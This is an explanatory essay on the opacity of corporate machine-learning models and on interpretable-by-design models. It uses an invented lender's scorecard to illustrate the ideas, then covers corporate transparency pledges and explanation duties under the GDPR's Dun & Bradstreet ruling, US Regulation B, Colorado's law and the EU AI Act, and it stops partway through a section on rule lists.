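# The black box problem in corporate AI: can design choices at the algorithm stage make systems transparent and auditable?

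## Why companies cannot see how their own models decide

In machine learning, a computer fits a mathematical function to past examples and then applies it to new cases. The resulting model is a black box if people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Companies use such models to screen job applicants, set prices and decide who gets a loan, and their own staff often cannot say why a model rejected a particular person. Writers on AI call this the black box problem. Legge (2026), in an explainer for Stanford's business school, gives examples involving loan applications, hospital beds and job interviews.

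In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale uses "black box" in two senses: a recording device, like the data monitors in planes and cars, and a system whose workings are hidden. He argues that companies record people in ever finer detail, while people have little idea what companies do with the records. Pasquale wrote mainly about what firms hide from outsiders. Machine learning adds a stranger case, in which a firm can inspect every number in its own model and still not understand the model's decision.

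One remedy is to choose a readable model before training begins. A readable model, which researchers call "interpretable by design" or "inherently interpretable", has a form that lets a person follow how it reaches its outputs. The argument is that the chosen algorithm fixes the model's form, that people can read this form to see how the system decides, and that they can therefore audit it. Every step of this argument uses words that have loose meanings in ordinary speech, especially "algorithm".

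### Algorithm, model and system

Newspapers use "the algorithm" to mean the learning algorithm, the model or the system. The learning algorithm is the procedure people write to fit a model to data. The model is the function that training produces, which turns inputs into outputs. The system is the model together with its data sources, its thresholds, the software around it and the people who act on its outputs.

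Take an invented lender with records of several thousand past loans. For each borrower it holds four numbers: the average age of the borrower's accounts in years, debt as a share of income, the number of late payments and the number of accounts in good standing. It also knows who repaid. The lender wants a function that turns the four numbers into a chance of repayment, and the simplest respectable choice is logistic regression. This multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and squeezes the total *z* into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

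*z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁ × age + *w*₂ × debt + *w*₃ × late + *w*₄ × good

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Counting the constant, there are five weights to find. Gradient descent, the standard learning algorithm, finds them by repeated correction. It starts with arbitrary values, say all zeros, which give every borrower a 50 per cent chance. It compares the predictions with what the past borrowers did and computes a total error, *E*. For each weight it then works out how steeply *E* would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly; this slope is the gradient. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and starts again. The heart of the procedure fits on one line, where η is the size of the step:

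*w* ← *w* − η × ∂*E*/∂*w*

Suppose the error stops falling at these values:

*z* = 1 + 0.1 × age − 3 × debt − 0.7 × late + 0.2 × good

An applicant has accounts that are six years old on average, debt at 0.4 of income, two late payments and four accounts in good standing. For this applicant, *z* = 1 + 0.6 − 1.2 − 1.4 + 0.8 = −0.2, which gives a 45 per cent chance of repayment. With one late payment instead of two, *z* would be 0.5 and the chance 62 per cent. Anyone can check this with a calculator, and a manager who thinks that 0.7 is too harsh a penalty for a late payment can identify the number to dispute.

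Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network that has three layers of 1,000 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of all the values from the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive or zero if it is not. The line of gradient descent above does not change, but the number of weights, including constants, rises from 5 to 2,008,001. The network still turns the same four numbers into a probability, but the only complete account of how it does so is about two million multiplications long.

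A lender that published its learning algorithm would therefore reveal only a textbook method, not which applicants it refuses. The same holds for language models, the networks behind chatbots. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, which contains everything needed to train and run a small language model in 200 lines of Python. "Everything else is just efficiency," he wrote. His example model learns to produce names from a list of 32,000 and has 4,192 weights, according to the summary in The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026). A programmer can read every line of the script but won't find the weights there, because training computes them from the names. Commercial models have billions of weights.

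The lender's two models differed in the form of the function, which the lender chose before running gradient descent. The algorithm stage is the point before training when a company chooses the model's type, architecture, constraints and inputs. A lender might also impose a monotonic constraint at this stage, which allows the output to move in only one direction as a given input rises, so that an extra late payment can never improve an applicant's score. People who talk about "choosing a transparent algorithm" nearly always mean choosing the form of the function.

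The model is one part of the system that decides on a loan. With the same model, a lender would reject an applicant at 45 per cent if its cut-off were 50 per cent, but approve the applicant if the cut-off were 40. An outsider who read the model's five weights would not learn the cut-off, or that a loan officer can override it.

### Where the opacity comes from

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell, a researcher at Berkeley, distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm classifies them: companies keep it secret, most people lack the technical skill to read it, and even skilled readers cannot understand learned models because of their scale and form. Each problem needs a different solution, and much confusion in the public debate comes from proposing the solution to one as if it solved another.

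Secrecy is the oldest source of opacity. Pasquale divides it into real secrecy (locks and passwords), legal secrecy (duties of confidentiality, trade secrets) and obfuscation, in which a firm answers an investigator's request with, for example, 30 million pages. Firms have a respectable reason for some of this secrecy, because a fully published formula invites gaming. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that a borrower can improve a debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which raises the score without making repayment more likely. Pasquale thinks firms also hide things for worse reasons. Whatever the reason, a court or legislature can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, so Pasquale defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility".

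When people cannot understand a model because they lack the technical skill, training or a competent explanation can solve the problem. Even the five-weight formula is opaque to an applicant who has never learned about exponentials, and most judges and executives would want help with it.

Opacity that comes from the scale and form of learned models is not "remediable". Even with full legal access to the lender's neural network and a month to study it, an expert cannot state the rule by which it refuses applicants, and further disclosure would not help.

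A fourth source of opacity, which has grown since Burrell's list, is that the company making the decision may have bought the model. Many deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system whether or not they built it, never see inside it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that a third of all AI uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17 per cent two years earlier. In human resources the share was 65 per cent. Among firms using AI or planning to, 46 per cent reported only a "partial understanding" of the technology they use and 34 per cent a complete one, a shortfall the survey attributes largely to third-party models. The firms assessed their own understanding, so the 34 per cent figure is probably too high.

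A choice at the algorithm stage directly addresses only one of these four sources, scale and form. The lender that picks the formula doesn't have to interpret two million numbers. The choice also helps somewhat with lack of skill, since a short formula takes less expertise to read than a network, but it doesn't reduce secrecy. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason, according to technical documentation from the company that Lipton cites. Yet Pasquale writes that a bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars without the borrower ever understanding exactly how it was reached. A readable model helps the deployer only if the seller hands it over, which depends on the contract.

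### Why a trained network resists reading

The lender's staff can print all 2,008,001 weights, record what every unit does for every applicant, and change any unit to see what happens. No one can examine a human brain so freely. But the staff have trouble turning those numbers into reasons, and this has several causes.

In the five-weight formula, a late payment lowers *z* by 0.7 for every applicant, but in the network its effect depends on the applicant's other inputs. A single unit in the first layer might compute late payments plus five times the debt ratio minus three, and pass on the result only when it is positive. If an applicant's debt is 0.6 of income, this unit responds from the first late payment, but if it is 0.2, the unit stays at zero until the third. One such unit is easy to describe, but the network has three layers of a thousand units, each layer feeding the next, so the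 effect of any input depends on which units are active for that applicant.

In ordinary software, a programmer can name a variable "late_payments" to tell the next programmer what it holds, but training a neural network does not label its units. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." They add that a network may use concepts for which people have no word. A unit's position within its layer carries no information either, because swapping two units along with all their connections does not change the function the network computes.

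Analysts can sometimes label the units one at a time by watching what each responds to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions an image-recognition network in which many early units clearly detect curves. The paper also reports that units with one clear role seem to be rare in large language models, where a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

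Their explanation is that networks store more features than they have units. A feature is a property of the input that the network has learned to register. They tested the idea on very small networks, one of which had to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present together, the network kept only the two most important and gave each its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Features that share dimensions interfere with each other, but the interference does little harm if they seldom appear together. Large networks can store many more features this way because, although a space of *n* dimensions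 has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

Elhage and colleagues used the name superposition for an arrangement in which each feature is spread over many units and each unit takes part in many features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the difficulty geometrically. The designers' architecture sets the axes, one per unit, but training determines which directions carry meaning, and those directions need not line up with the axes.

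Researchers have not settled how far the toy result applies to full-sized networks. Elhage and colleagues themselves said it was very unclear what to generalise. Four years on, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and cite work in which units had mixed meanings even though the network had enough units for every feature. Mixed units are well documented, but researchers still dispute the cause. A bank analyst who wants to label units has the same problem whichever explanation is right. Barez and colleagues also argue that superposition results from permissive architecture, and that designers could restrict it in advance. If they are right, design choices at the algorithm stage partly determine even this kind of illegibility, and some researchers now build language models on that basis.

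### Three senses of "transparent"

It is fair to call the lender's formula transparent and its network opaque, but the distinction fails as a general rule about types of model. Lipton's paper is the standard account of why. Lipton found that researchers were using "interpretable" for several different properties, and separated three senses in which a model can be transparent.

The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. The five-weight formula passes, and so does a small decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. A tree twenty questions deep fails because it can have over a million end points, too many for anyone to hold in mind, even though following a single applicant through it takes only twenty steps. Lipton therefore suggests that the size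 of a model and the work needed for one prediction might count as separate tests. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently readable, and that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about very large sets of simple rules. Researchers who compare models now account for this in their experiments. For instance, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees so that they remain simulatable.

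The most common type of model in the Bank of England survey, at 32 per cent of uses, was gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree may be clear on its own, but a person cannot simulate the sum of several hundred, just as they cannot simulate a neural network.

Decomposability is a weaker requirement: each input, weight and calculation must have a meaning of its own, even if the whole model is too large to take in. Lipton's example is a decision tree with a node that reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A linear formula does not meet the requirement if its inputs are anonymous or heavily processed, because no one can interpret a weight of 0.3 on "component 17". Companies are often tempted to build such inputs because a simple formula may need them to predict as well as a neural network does on raw data. Even when an input is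 clearly labelled, the meaning of its weight can depend on the other inputs. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity, so someone who sees only a positive weight could wrongly conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

The last sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning algorithm. For linear models, mathematicians know the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on new data. This guarantee is useful to a company that retrains its model every night without human supervision. Lipton judged in 2016 that deep networks lack this transparency, because their training methods work but nobody could guarantee beforehand that they would work on a new problem.

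Later papers depart from this definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* applies the term to models whose mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny, which covers the model but not its training. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* uses the term similarly and gives the example of a nearest-neighbour model, which finds the past case most like the new one and copies its label. If "open to scrutiny" is read loosely enough, the lender's network would qualify as soon as the lender published its weights. A company that calls its AI transparent should therefore say in which sense, as Lipton asked researchers to do.

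### Transparency, explanation and auditability

Transparency, explanation and auditability are distinct, and a system can have one without the others, so people may be able to read a system without being able to audit it. Transparency is the availability of information on how a system was built and how it decides. It depends on the audience, since an applicant may learn nothing from information that is useful to an engineer. An explanation is an account of a particular output. A system is auditable if an independent party can check claims about it using records, tests and access to the system.

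Suppose the lender publishes its five-weight formula on its website but gives refused applicants no reasons, does not show them the figures it holds on them, and keeps no record of which version of the formula it used for each applicant. The model is fully transparent, but an applicant cannot work out her own result, and an outside examiner cannot confirm that the published formula was the one used last March.

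A second lender uses a secret network and sends each refused applicant a letter with a reason code, a short standard statement of a factor that lowered the score, such as "too many recent late payments". The code is a post-hoc explanation, because separate software produces it after the network has made its decision. No one outside the firm can test the explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the network computed. Lipton warns that explanations tuned to satisfy people can be plausible but misleading, and compares them to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often hidden racial or gender discrimination.

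A third lender also uses a neural network that nobody can interpret, and it gives no reasons for its decisions. But it keeps a frozen copy of every version and a log of every decision, and it lets an independent examiner submit unlimited test applications. If the lender claims that changing an applicant's sex on the form never changes the outcome, the examiner can change that entry in ten thousand past applications, rerun them and count how many decisions change.

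## What a "no black box" promise commits a company to

### What companies have said

In February 2020 the German engineering group Bosch published a code of ethics for the AI in its products. "If AI is a black box, then people won't trust it," its technology chief, Michael Bolle, said in the press release *AI code of ethics*. The code has five guidelines. The one on explainability, which also appears on Bosch's *Code of Ethics for AI* web page, reads in full: "We want to develop safe, robust, and explainable AI products." Bosch called its rules ethical "red lines", but this one commits the company only to an aim. It doesn't specify who should be able to explain a product, to whom and in how much detail, or what Bosch will do with a product that nobody can explain.

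The code's rule on human control is firmer. AI should not make decisions that affect people without "a human arbiter", and Bosch describes three ways to provide one. A person may use AI purely as an aid, for example to classify objects. A person may be able to override the system at any time, as a driver can with a parking assistant. Nobody can step in with an emergency brake, so engineers set limits during development, the system decides alone whether to brake, and the engineers check afterwards that it stayed within the limits. This is reasonable for a brake, but it stretches "human arbiter" to include an engineer who chose a parameter during development. It also relies on testing how the system behaves, which engineers can do without understanding the model.

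The credit bureau Equifax makes a narrower and more definite claim in *Explainable AI for Credit Scoring*, an undated sales page for its Australian One Score. It concedes that machine learning has a "black-box nature" but promises that in this product "explainability goals are built-in at the design stage". The score comes from a neural network with a monotonic constraint. Equifax says the reasons for a refusal come from "exactly the same model" as the score rather than from a separate approximation.

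A lender could test part of this claim by adding one late payment to each of ten thousand credit files and rescoring them. Any score that rose would count against the claim. But a rule that a late payment never raises a score doesn't tell anyone how much it lowers a particular borrower's score. Equifax also doesn't say who, if anyone, can follow the network from a borrower's file to a score. It seems to use "explainable" to mean that it can give consumers reason codes, a promise that doesn't cover records or outside examiners.

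Other companies make promises about what a system is for. YouTube, for example, says that its recommendations "help you discover more of the videos that you love". Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) discuss this statement in *AI Transparency in Practice*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, noting that outsiders do not know which measures YouTube's model maximises and that the video a user is most likely to watch may not be one they love. Even with a readable model, outsiders could not check the statement unless YouTube also disclosed what it had trained the model to predict.

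### Six undertakings that someone could check

Customers can hold a company to a promise only if the promise specifies who must be able to do what, and what result would count as failure. Stated that way, "no black box" could mean any or all of six things.

| Undertaking | Who must be able to do what | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can follow the model | An employee who did not build the model can take one applicant's data, work out the result and say which inputs moved it | The employee can only run the software and report what comes out |
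| Affected people get true and specific reasons | A refused applicant can tell which facts counted against her and use them to contest the decision | The reason would fit any refusal, or the factor it names played no part |
| Deployers get usable instructions | An organisation that bought the model can interpret an output, recognise cases the model does not suit and answer a customer's question | The buyer has to ask the seller for reasons, and the seller has none or will not give them |
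| Records allow a reconstruction | Someone who was not there can rerun an old decision with the same model version, data and cut-off | The company has lost one of these, or the rerun gives a different outcome |
| Outsiders may verify | An examiner whom the company does not control can choose the test cases and see the results | The company offers a summary of its own tests instead |
| The company forgoes models that fail | A named person can block a launch because the model fails one of the tests above, even if it predicts better | The company launches the model anyway, or has no written test that a model could fail |

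A company can keep some of these undertakings while breaking others. The invented lender, for example, published its formula but kept no record of versions. A reason can also be true but too general to be useful, such as "You did not meet our criteria", which applies to every refused applicant. A more specific reason, such as "Too many recent late payments", may not reflect how the model made its decision.

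Sellers and buyers of models need to make separate promises. A bank that buys a scoring model may promise its customers, in good faith, reasons for its decisions, then discover that its contract entitles it only to a score. This is common because many firms buy their models from outside suppliers.

Neither Bosch nor Equifax promises to forgo unreadable models, which is the promise that costs money. Without that promise, a company can call readability a goal and still launch an unreadable model because it predicts slightly better. Bosch's wording would allow this, since it commits the company only to wanting an explainable product.

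Legislators and judges have had to be more exact than companies, because someone eventually has to decide whether a company's letter to a customer explained enough. The most detailed such decision concerns a mobile phone contract.

### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in court papers, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people subject to automated decisions a right to this information. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from saying more than it already had.

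The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this explanation inadequate because CK could not tell from it how the company had arrived at her score. The decision became final, and CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused, saying the company had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing new since the ruling.

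CK sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what a proper answer would contain. The expert said it should include the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

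The Vienna court had particular reason to want a check, because the explanation CK had received appeared to describe a different calculation from the one used to refuse her. The information Dun & Bradstreet had given her, including a score, presented her as a very good credit risk, while the profile behind the refusal presented her as someone who could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court referred its questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. That court had already decided in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this applies when the firm receiving the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with someone. A scoring company therefore cannot escape the duty by pointing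 out that its client made the final choice.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The court reasoned that the GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and express their point of view, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The company must therefore explain, concisely and in plain language, which of her data it used and how, however complex the process is. If the company did give CK one result and the operator another, it would also have to explain the difference.

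The judges also held that a company does not meet this duty by sending "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and clear enough to count as an explanation. By that standard, the invented lender could not meet its duty to a refused applicant by sending her its five weights, even though they are complete and accurate.

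The judges suggested that in cases like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The lender could tell the applicant with a 45 per cent chance of repayment that one late payment instead of two would have raised her chance to 62 per cent, above the cut-off of 50. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm, but must explain*, a commentary from CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, calls this a good method.

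The company can still choose what to mention. The same applicant would also have reached the cut-off if her debt had been a third of her income instead of 40%, or if she had held a fifth account in good standing. A lender that mentioned only the fifth account might prompt her to open one without ever telling her how much the late payments had lowered her score. The judgment does not settle which of these true statements a company must choose, though one that hid the main reason would hardly help her contest the decision.

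Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. But it did not order the company to give CK everything. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the individual may see. The authority's staff are bound by professional secrecy, so the company does not lose its secret by disclosing it to them.

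Much of the expert's list, including the formula and the other people's scores, could therefore still matter as evidence, even though none of it would be an adequate explanation for CK. An authority that holds the formula and the inputs can check whether the company's plain-language account is true, but CK cannot do so from the account alone. The Vienna court then had to apply the ruling, because the Court of Justice of the European Union does not decide the underlying dispute, according to its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

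The ruling does not require a company to use a readable model. A company with a neural network could change one input at a time, rerun the network and truthfully report what would have altered the outcome, even if nobody understood the network. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation of a calculation that did not take place. A company can check its explanation of a readable model by reading the model, but has to check its explanation of a neural network by experiment.

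### Reasons for refusal in American law

For decades, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has required American lenders that refuse credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The regulation has no exception for complicated models, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau pointed out in circulars in 2022 and 2023. Because those circulars are only guidance, which the agency can withdraw without changing the regulation, the regulation is the better starting point for a company working out its obligations.

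Regulation B requires less than the European ruling in one respect. The official commentary lets a lender name a factor, such as "length of residence", without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. The applicant then learns which factor mattered, but not necessarily what would have changed the result.

Colorado's new statute reaches well beyond lending. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, education, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. When such a decision goes against someone, the deployer has thirty days to provide three things:

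- a plain-language description of the decision and of the tool's role in it;
- instructions for finding out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used;
- an explanation of the person's rights to correct wrong data and to ask for human review.

The list does not include reasons. The statute's wording alone would let an employer write that it had rejected an application and that a scoring tool had ranked the candidates for a recruiter, without saying why this candidate ranked low. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a duty to "provide explanations following adverse outcomes". That description is fair as long as readers do not give "explanations" the meaning it has in the Austrian case.

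The statute requires that the person reviewing a contested decision have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the tool's output, though not its source code, weights or other trade secrets. So somebody inside the company has to be able to find out what drove the output, at least in the cases that reach a reviewer. Those may be few, because a company must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

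The statute gives some support to two other undertakings. Developers must give deployers instructions, known limitations and the information deployers need for their notices, and must tell them if anything is withheld. Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for three years, which can include version identifiers and change logs. A deployer may leave trade secrets out of its notice if it tells the person that it has withheld something. Under the European arrangement, the secret instead goes to an authority that decides whether the person may see it.

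Outside verification is weaker. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company sixty days to correct a violation before taking action. The statute replaced a broader 2024 law. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new law dropped the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

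Colorado's Department of Law then proposed requiring the reasons that the legislature had left out. Under its August 2026 draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a deployer would have had to state the principal reasons "with specificity", and a reference to internal standards or policies would not have counted, just as under Regulation B. A deployer that was "not able to accurately explain" why a tool had influenced a decision would have been breaking the law. The law firm Fisher Phillips advised employers in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) that a tool would be unusable for employment decisions in Colorado if its vendor could not produce the principal reasons behind an individual output, which would have made forgoing such tools a legal duty.

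Even so, the draft's examples set a modest standard. "Credit score and length of employment" would have been specific enough as a principal reason, although a credit score is the output of a model that the applicant cannot see. A separate clause partly addressed this by requiring the deployer to disclose the score and identify the personal data behind it. In another example, a bank sends a debt to collections and tells the customer that it inferred her likelihood of repaying from her location, credit score and payment history. She would learn which data the bank used, but not whether her location or her payment history mattered more.

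The department refined the August wording of the disclosure duties in an interim draft of 6 October, which Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) summarises. It adopted its rules on 19 November, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), so the August wording should not be treated as the law. Enforcement may also begin later than the statute takes effect, because Elon Musk's AI company xAI is challenging the legislation in federal court. The law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, and that the attorney general cannot enforce the statute until 14 days after the court has ruled on that motion.

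### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest of these laws to regulating the algorithm stage. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring and recruitment, to design them so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use, but instructions alone do not meet the duty if deployers cannot interpret the output.

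The Act leaves open how much transparency is enough. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky complained in 2023 that the draft required an "appropriate" level without defining it, and the adopted text still uses that standard. A provider could argue that a neural network with well-tested reason codes satisfies Article 13, and a regulator could disagree. The article does not specify which types of model are acceptable or unacceptable.

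Article 86 lets someone whom a decision significantly affects ask the deployer to explain the role that a high-risk system played and the main elements of the decision. CDBF suggests that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling could help determine how far this right extends. If courts read the ruling and Article 86 together, a deployer that bought its system would need enough information from the provider to explain what actually happened, and Articles 13 and 86 would depend on each other in practice.

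An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A company that promises its European customers interpretable systems is promising something the Act's design rules do not yet require. Its duties under the GDPR, including those in the Austrian case, already apply.

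### Whether companies keep such promises

There is little evidence on this, and some of the most useful comes from people who build AI systems. For the Mozilla study, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky surveyed 52 of them, including engineers, data scientists and product managers, and interviewed seven more. All the survey participants worked on AI transparency within their organisations. Only 19 completed all 48 questions, so many of the results are based on about two dozen answers or fewer.

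The builders said that their leaders rarely made transparency a priority. They themselves worked on it mainly to debug models and make them more accurate, and least of all for legal compliance and audits. One interviewee's managers would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory. Colleagues could discuss ethics, but the discussions could not lead to decisions that would hurt the business. A company run this way cannot keep a promise to give up models that fail, whatever its code of ethics contains.

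Formal authority was more common than this suggests. Thirty-one of the 52 had some veto power over decisions about AI, and the other 21 had only an advisory role. But one respondent described being free to raise concerns, though other people's approvals could override the recommendation. The survey does not show how often anyone used a veto, so readers cannot tell whether the promise ever required a company to give anything up.

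None of the 19 builders who answered the question about post-hoc explanation tools fully trusted the results. Sixty-three per cent distrusted them outright, and the rest were sceptical or unsure. Some said the tools produced wrong or misleading explanations. Interviewees added that the specialists who receive the explanations often do not admit when they don't understand them, so the builders never hear that anything is wrong. If a company's own transparency staff do not believe its explanations, it has little basis for telling customers that the reasons in a refusal letter are true. A few interviewees preferred linear models for this reason, and Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky recommend models that are interpretable by design where people need to be able to trace a decision.

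The builders were more confident, though not completely, about what their systems were for. Of 24 who answered, 92 per cent said they understood which measure their system maximised. Only 68 per cent of 25 respondents thought that measure matched the system's stated goal. The others saw a difference or doubted that the measure was appropriate. In those companies, a person could interpret the model correctly and still be mistaken about what the company was using it to achieve.

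The sample is small and does not represent the whole industry. Mozilla looked for people with experience of transparency work, so companies that employ nobody in such a role are missing, and their record is probably worse. On the other hand, specialists may judge explanation tools more harshly than other users would. The answers also predate the Dun & Bradstreet ruling and the Colorado statute, so legal compliance may now rank higher among companies' motives.

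In the Austrian litigation, judges examined what a company had told a customer. Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a short, plainly worded answer that was easy to follow, but it did not let her see how the company had reached her score, and it may have described the wrong calculation. The case gives readers of a "no black box" promise a reason to ask who will check the explanations before asking the usual question of whether they will be clear.

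### The argument in four premises

A company that has made these promises could wait until it has trained a model and then look for ways to explain it. The alternative is to choose a readable model at the algorithm stage. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The chosen algorithm fixes the model's form.
2. The people who need to read that form can read it.
3. Reading it shows how the system decides.
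4. What people can read, they can audit.

"Algorithm" here means the type of function and the constraints on it. "The people who need to read that form" include the company's analysts, deployers and the people a decision affects. A formula was of no use to CK, and the Court of Justice did not expect it to be, so for her the premise can only mean that someone else reads the model and tells her truthfully what it did.

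Explaining how the system decides requires describing not only the model's form but also everything around the model, such as the cut-off and the loan officer who can override the model. An audit also assumes that the model the examiner reads is the one that made the decision.

If all four premises hold, a company that picks a readable model can let its staff follow it, give applicants true reasons and open itself to outside examiners. The premises do not cover the other undertakings. The company has to promise separately to give buyers instructions, keep past versions of the model and not replace it with a more accurate network.

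## Models built so that people can read them

A company's design choices at the algorithm stage limit which models training can produce. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes algorithms designed for accuracy that happen to produce readable models from algorithms designed to favour readability.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) criticises reviews of the field for blurring the difference between designing a readable model and explaining a black box. A company that fixes a model's form in advance knows something about every output the model will produce.

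### Points scorecards

Banks have used logistic regression for decades, often in the form of a scorecard. The invented lender's five-weight formula is most of the way there. Its total, *z*, is the logarithm of the odds of repayment, meaning the chance that a borrower repays divided by the chance that she does not. A scorecard converts these odds into points:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

The lender sets the scale by choosing a score for particular odds and the number of points that doubles the odds. The documentation for Toad, a scorecard software package, uses 600 points for odds of 50 to 1 and 20 points to double them. The factor is then 20 / ln 2 = 28.85, and the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 50 = 487.12. On this scale, the applicant with a *z* of −0.2 scores 481. Each late payment lowers *z* by 0.7, which takes 20 points off her score and halves her odds.

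Most scorecards also divide each input into bands. In an example from Equifax's *Explainable AI in Practice*, the bands of one input earn 0, 40, 60 and 75 points. To set the points, an analyst first calculates each band's "weight of evidence", which is the natural logarithm of the share of all good borrowers who fall in the band divided by the share of all bad borrowers who do. If 30 per cent of good borrowers and 15 per cent of bad ones had no late payments, the weight of evidence for that band is ln(0.30 / 0.15), or 0.69. Logistic regression then finds one weight for the whole input. If that weight is 1, the band earns 28.85 × 0.69 = 20 points, plus its share of the constant.

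Bands let a scorecard capture a curved relationship that a straight line would miss, and they give analysts a place to intervene. MathWorks' *Case study for a credit scorecard analysis* tells analysts to review every band after the software has set it, and to prefer bands whose weight of evidence rises or falls steadily. *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard*, a textbook chapter, attributes the survival of scorecards partly to auditors' ability to check them band by band.

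A scorecard always gives the same points to everyone in a given band, so it cannot give a late payment more weight when the borrower is deep in debt unless somebody thinks of that combination and adds it as an input.

The guarantee makes reason codes easy to calculate. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, describe the industry's standard method, "points below maximum". For each input, the lender takes the value that would earn the most points, subtracts the applicant's value and multiplies by the weight:

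points lost = weight × (best value − actual value)

Suppose the lender counts at most eight accounts in good standing and eight years of average account age. The applicant loses 1.4 (40 points) for two late payments, 1.2 (35 points) for debt at 0.4 of income, 0.8 (23 points) for having only four good accounts, and 0.2 (6 points) for an average account age of six years. The letter would name late payments first because they lower the score most.

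But the order of the reasons depends on where the lender capped the inputs. If account age were capped at 25 years, she would lose 0.1 × 19 = 1.9, or 55 points, and the main reason would become that her accounts are too new, even though her file and her chance of repayment would be the same. So the analyst who sets an input's range before training also decides, perhaps without noticing, which reasons appear in some refusal letters.

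### Rule lists

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements. A person reads from the top and stops at the first statement that applies. The lender's might be:

1. If the applicant has three or more late payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debt is above half of income and the accounts are less than two years old on average, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

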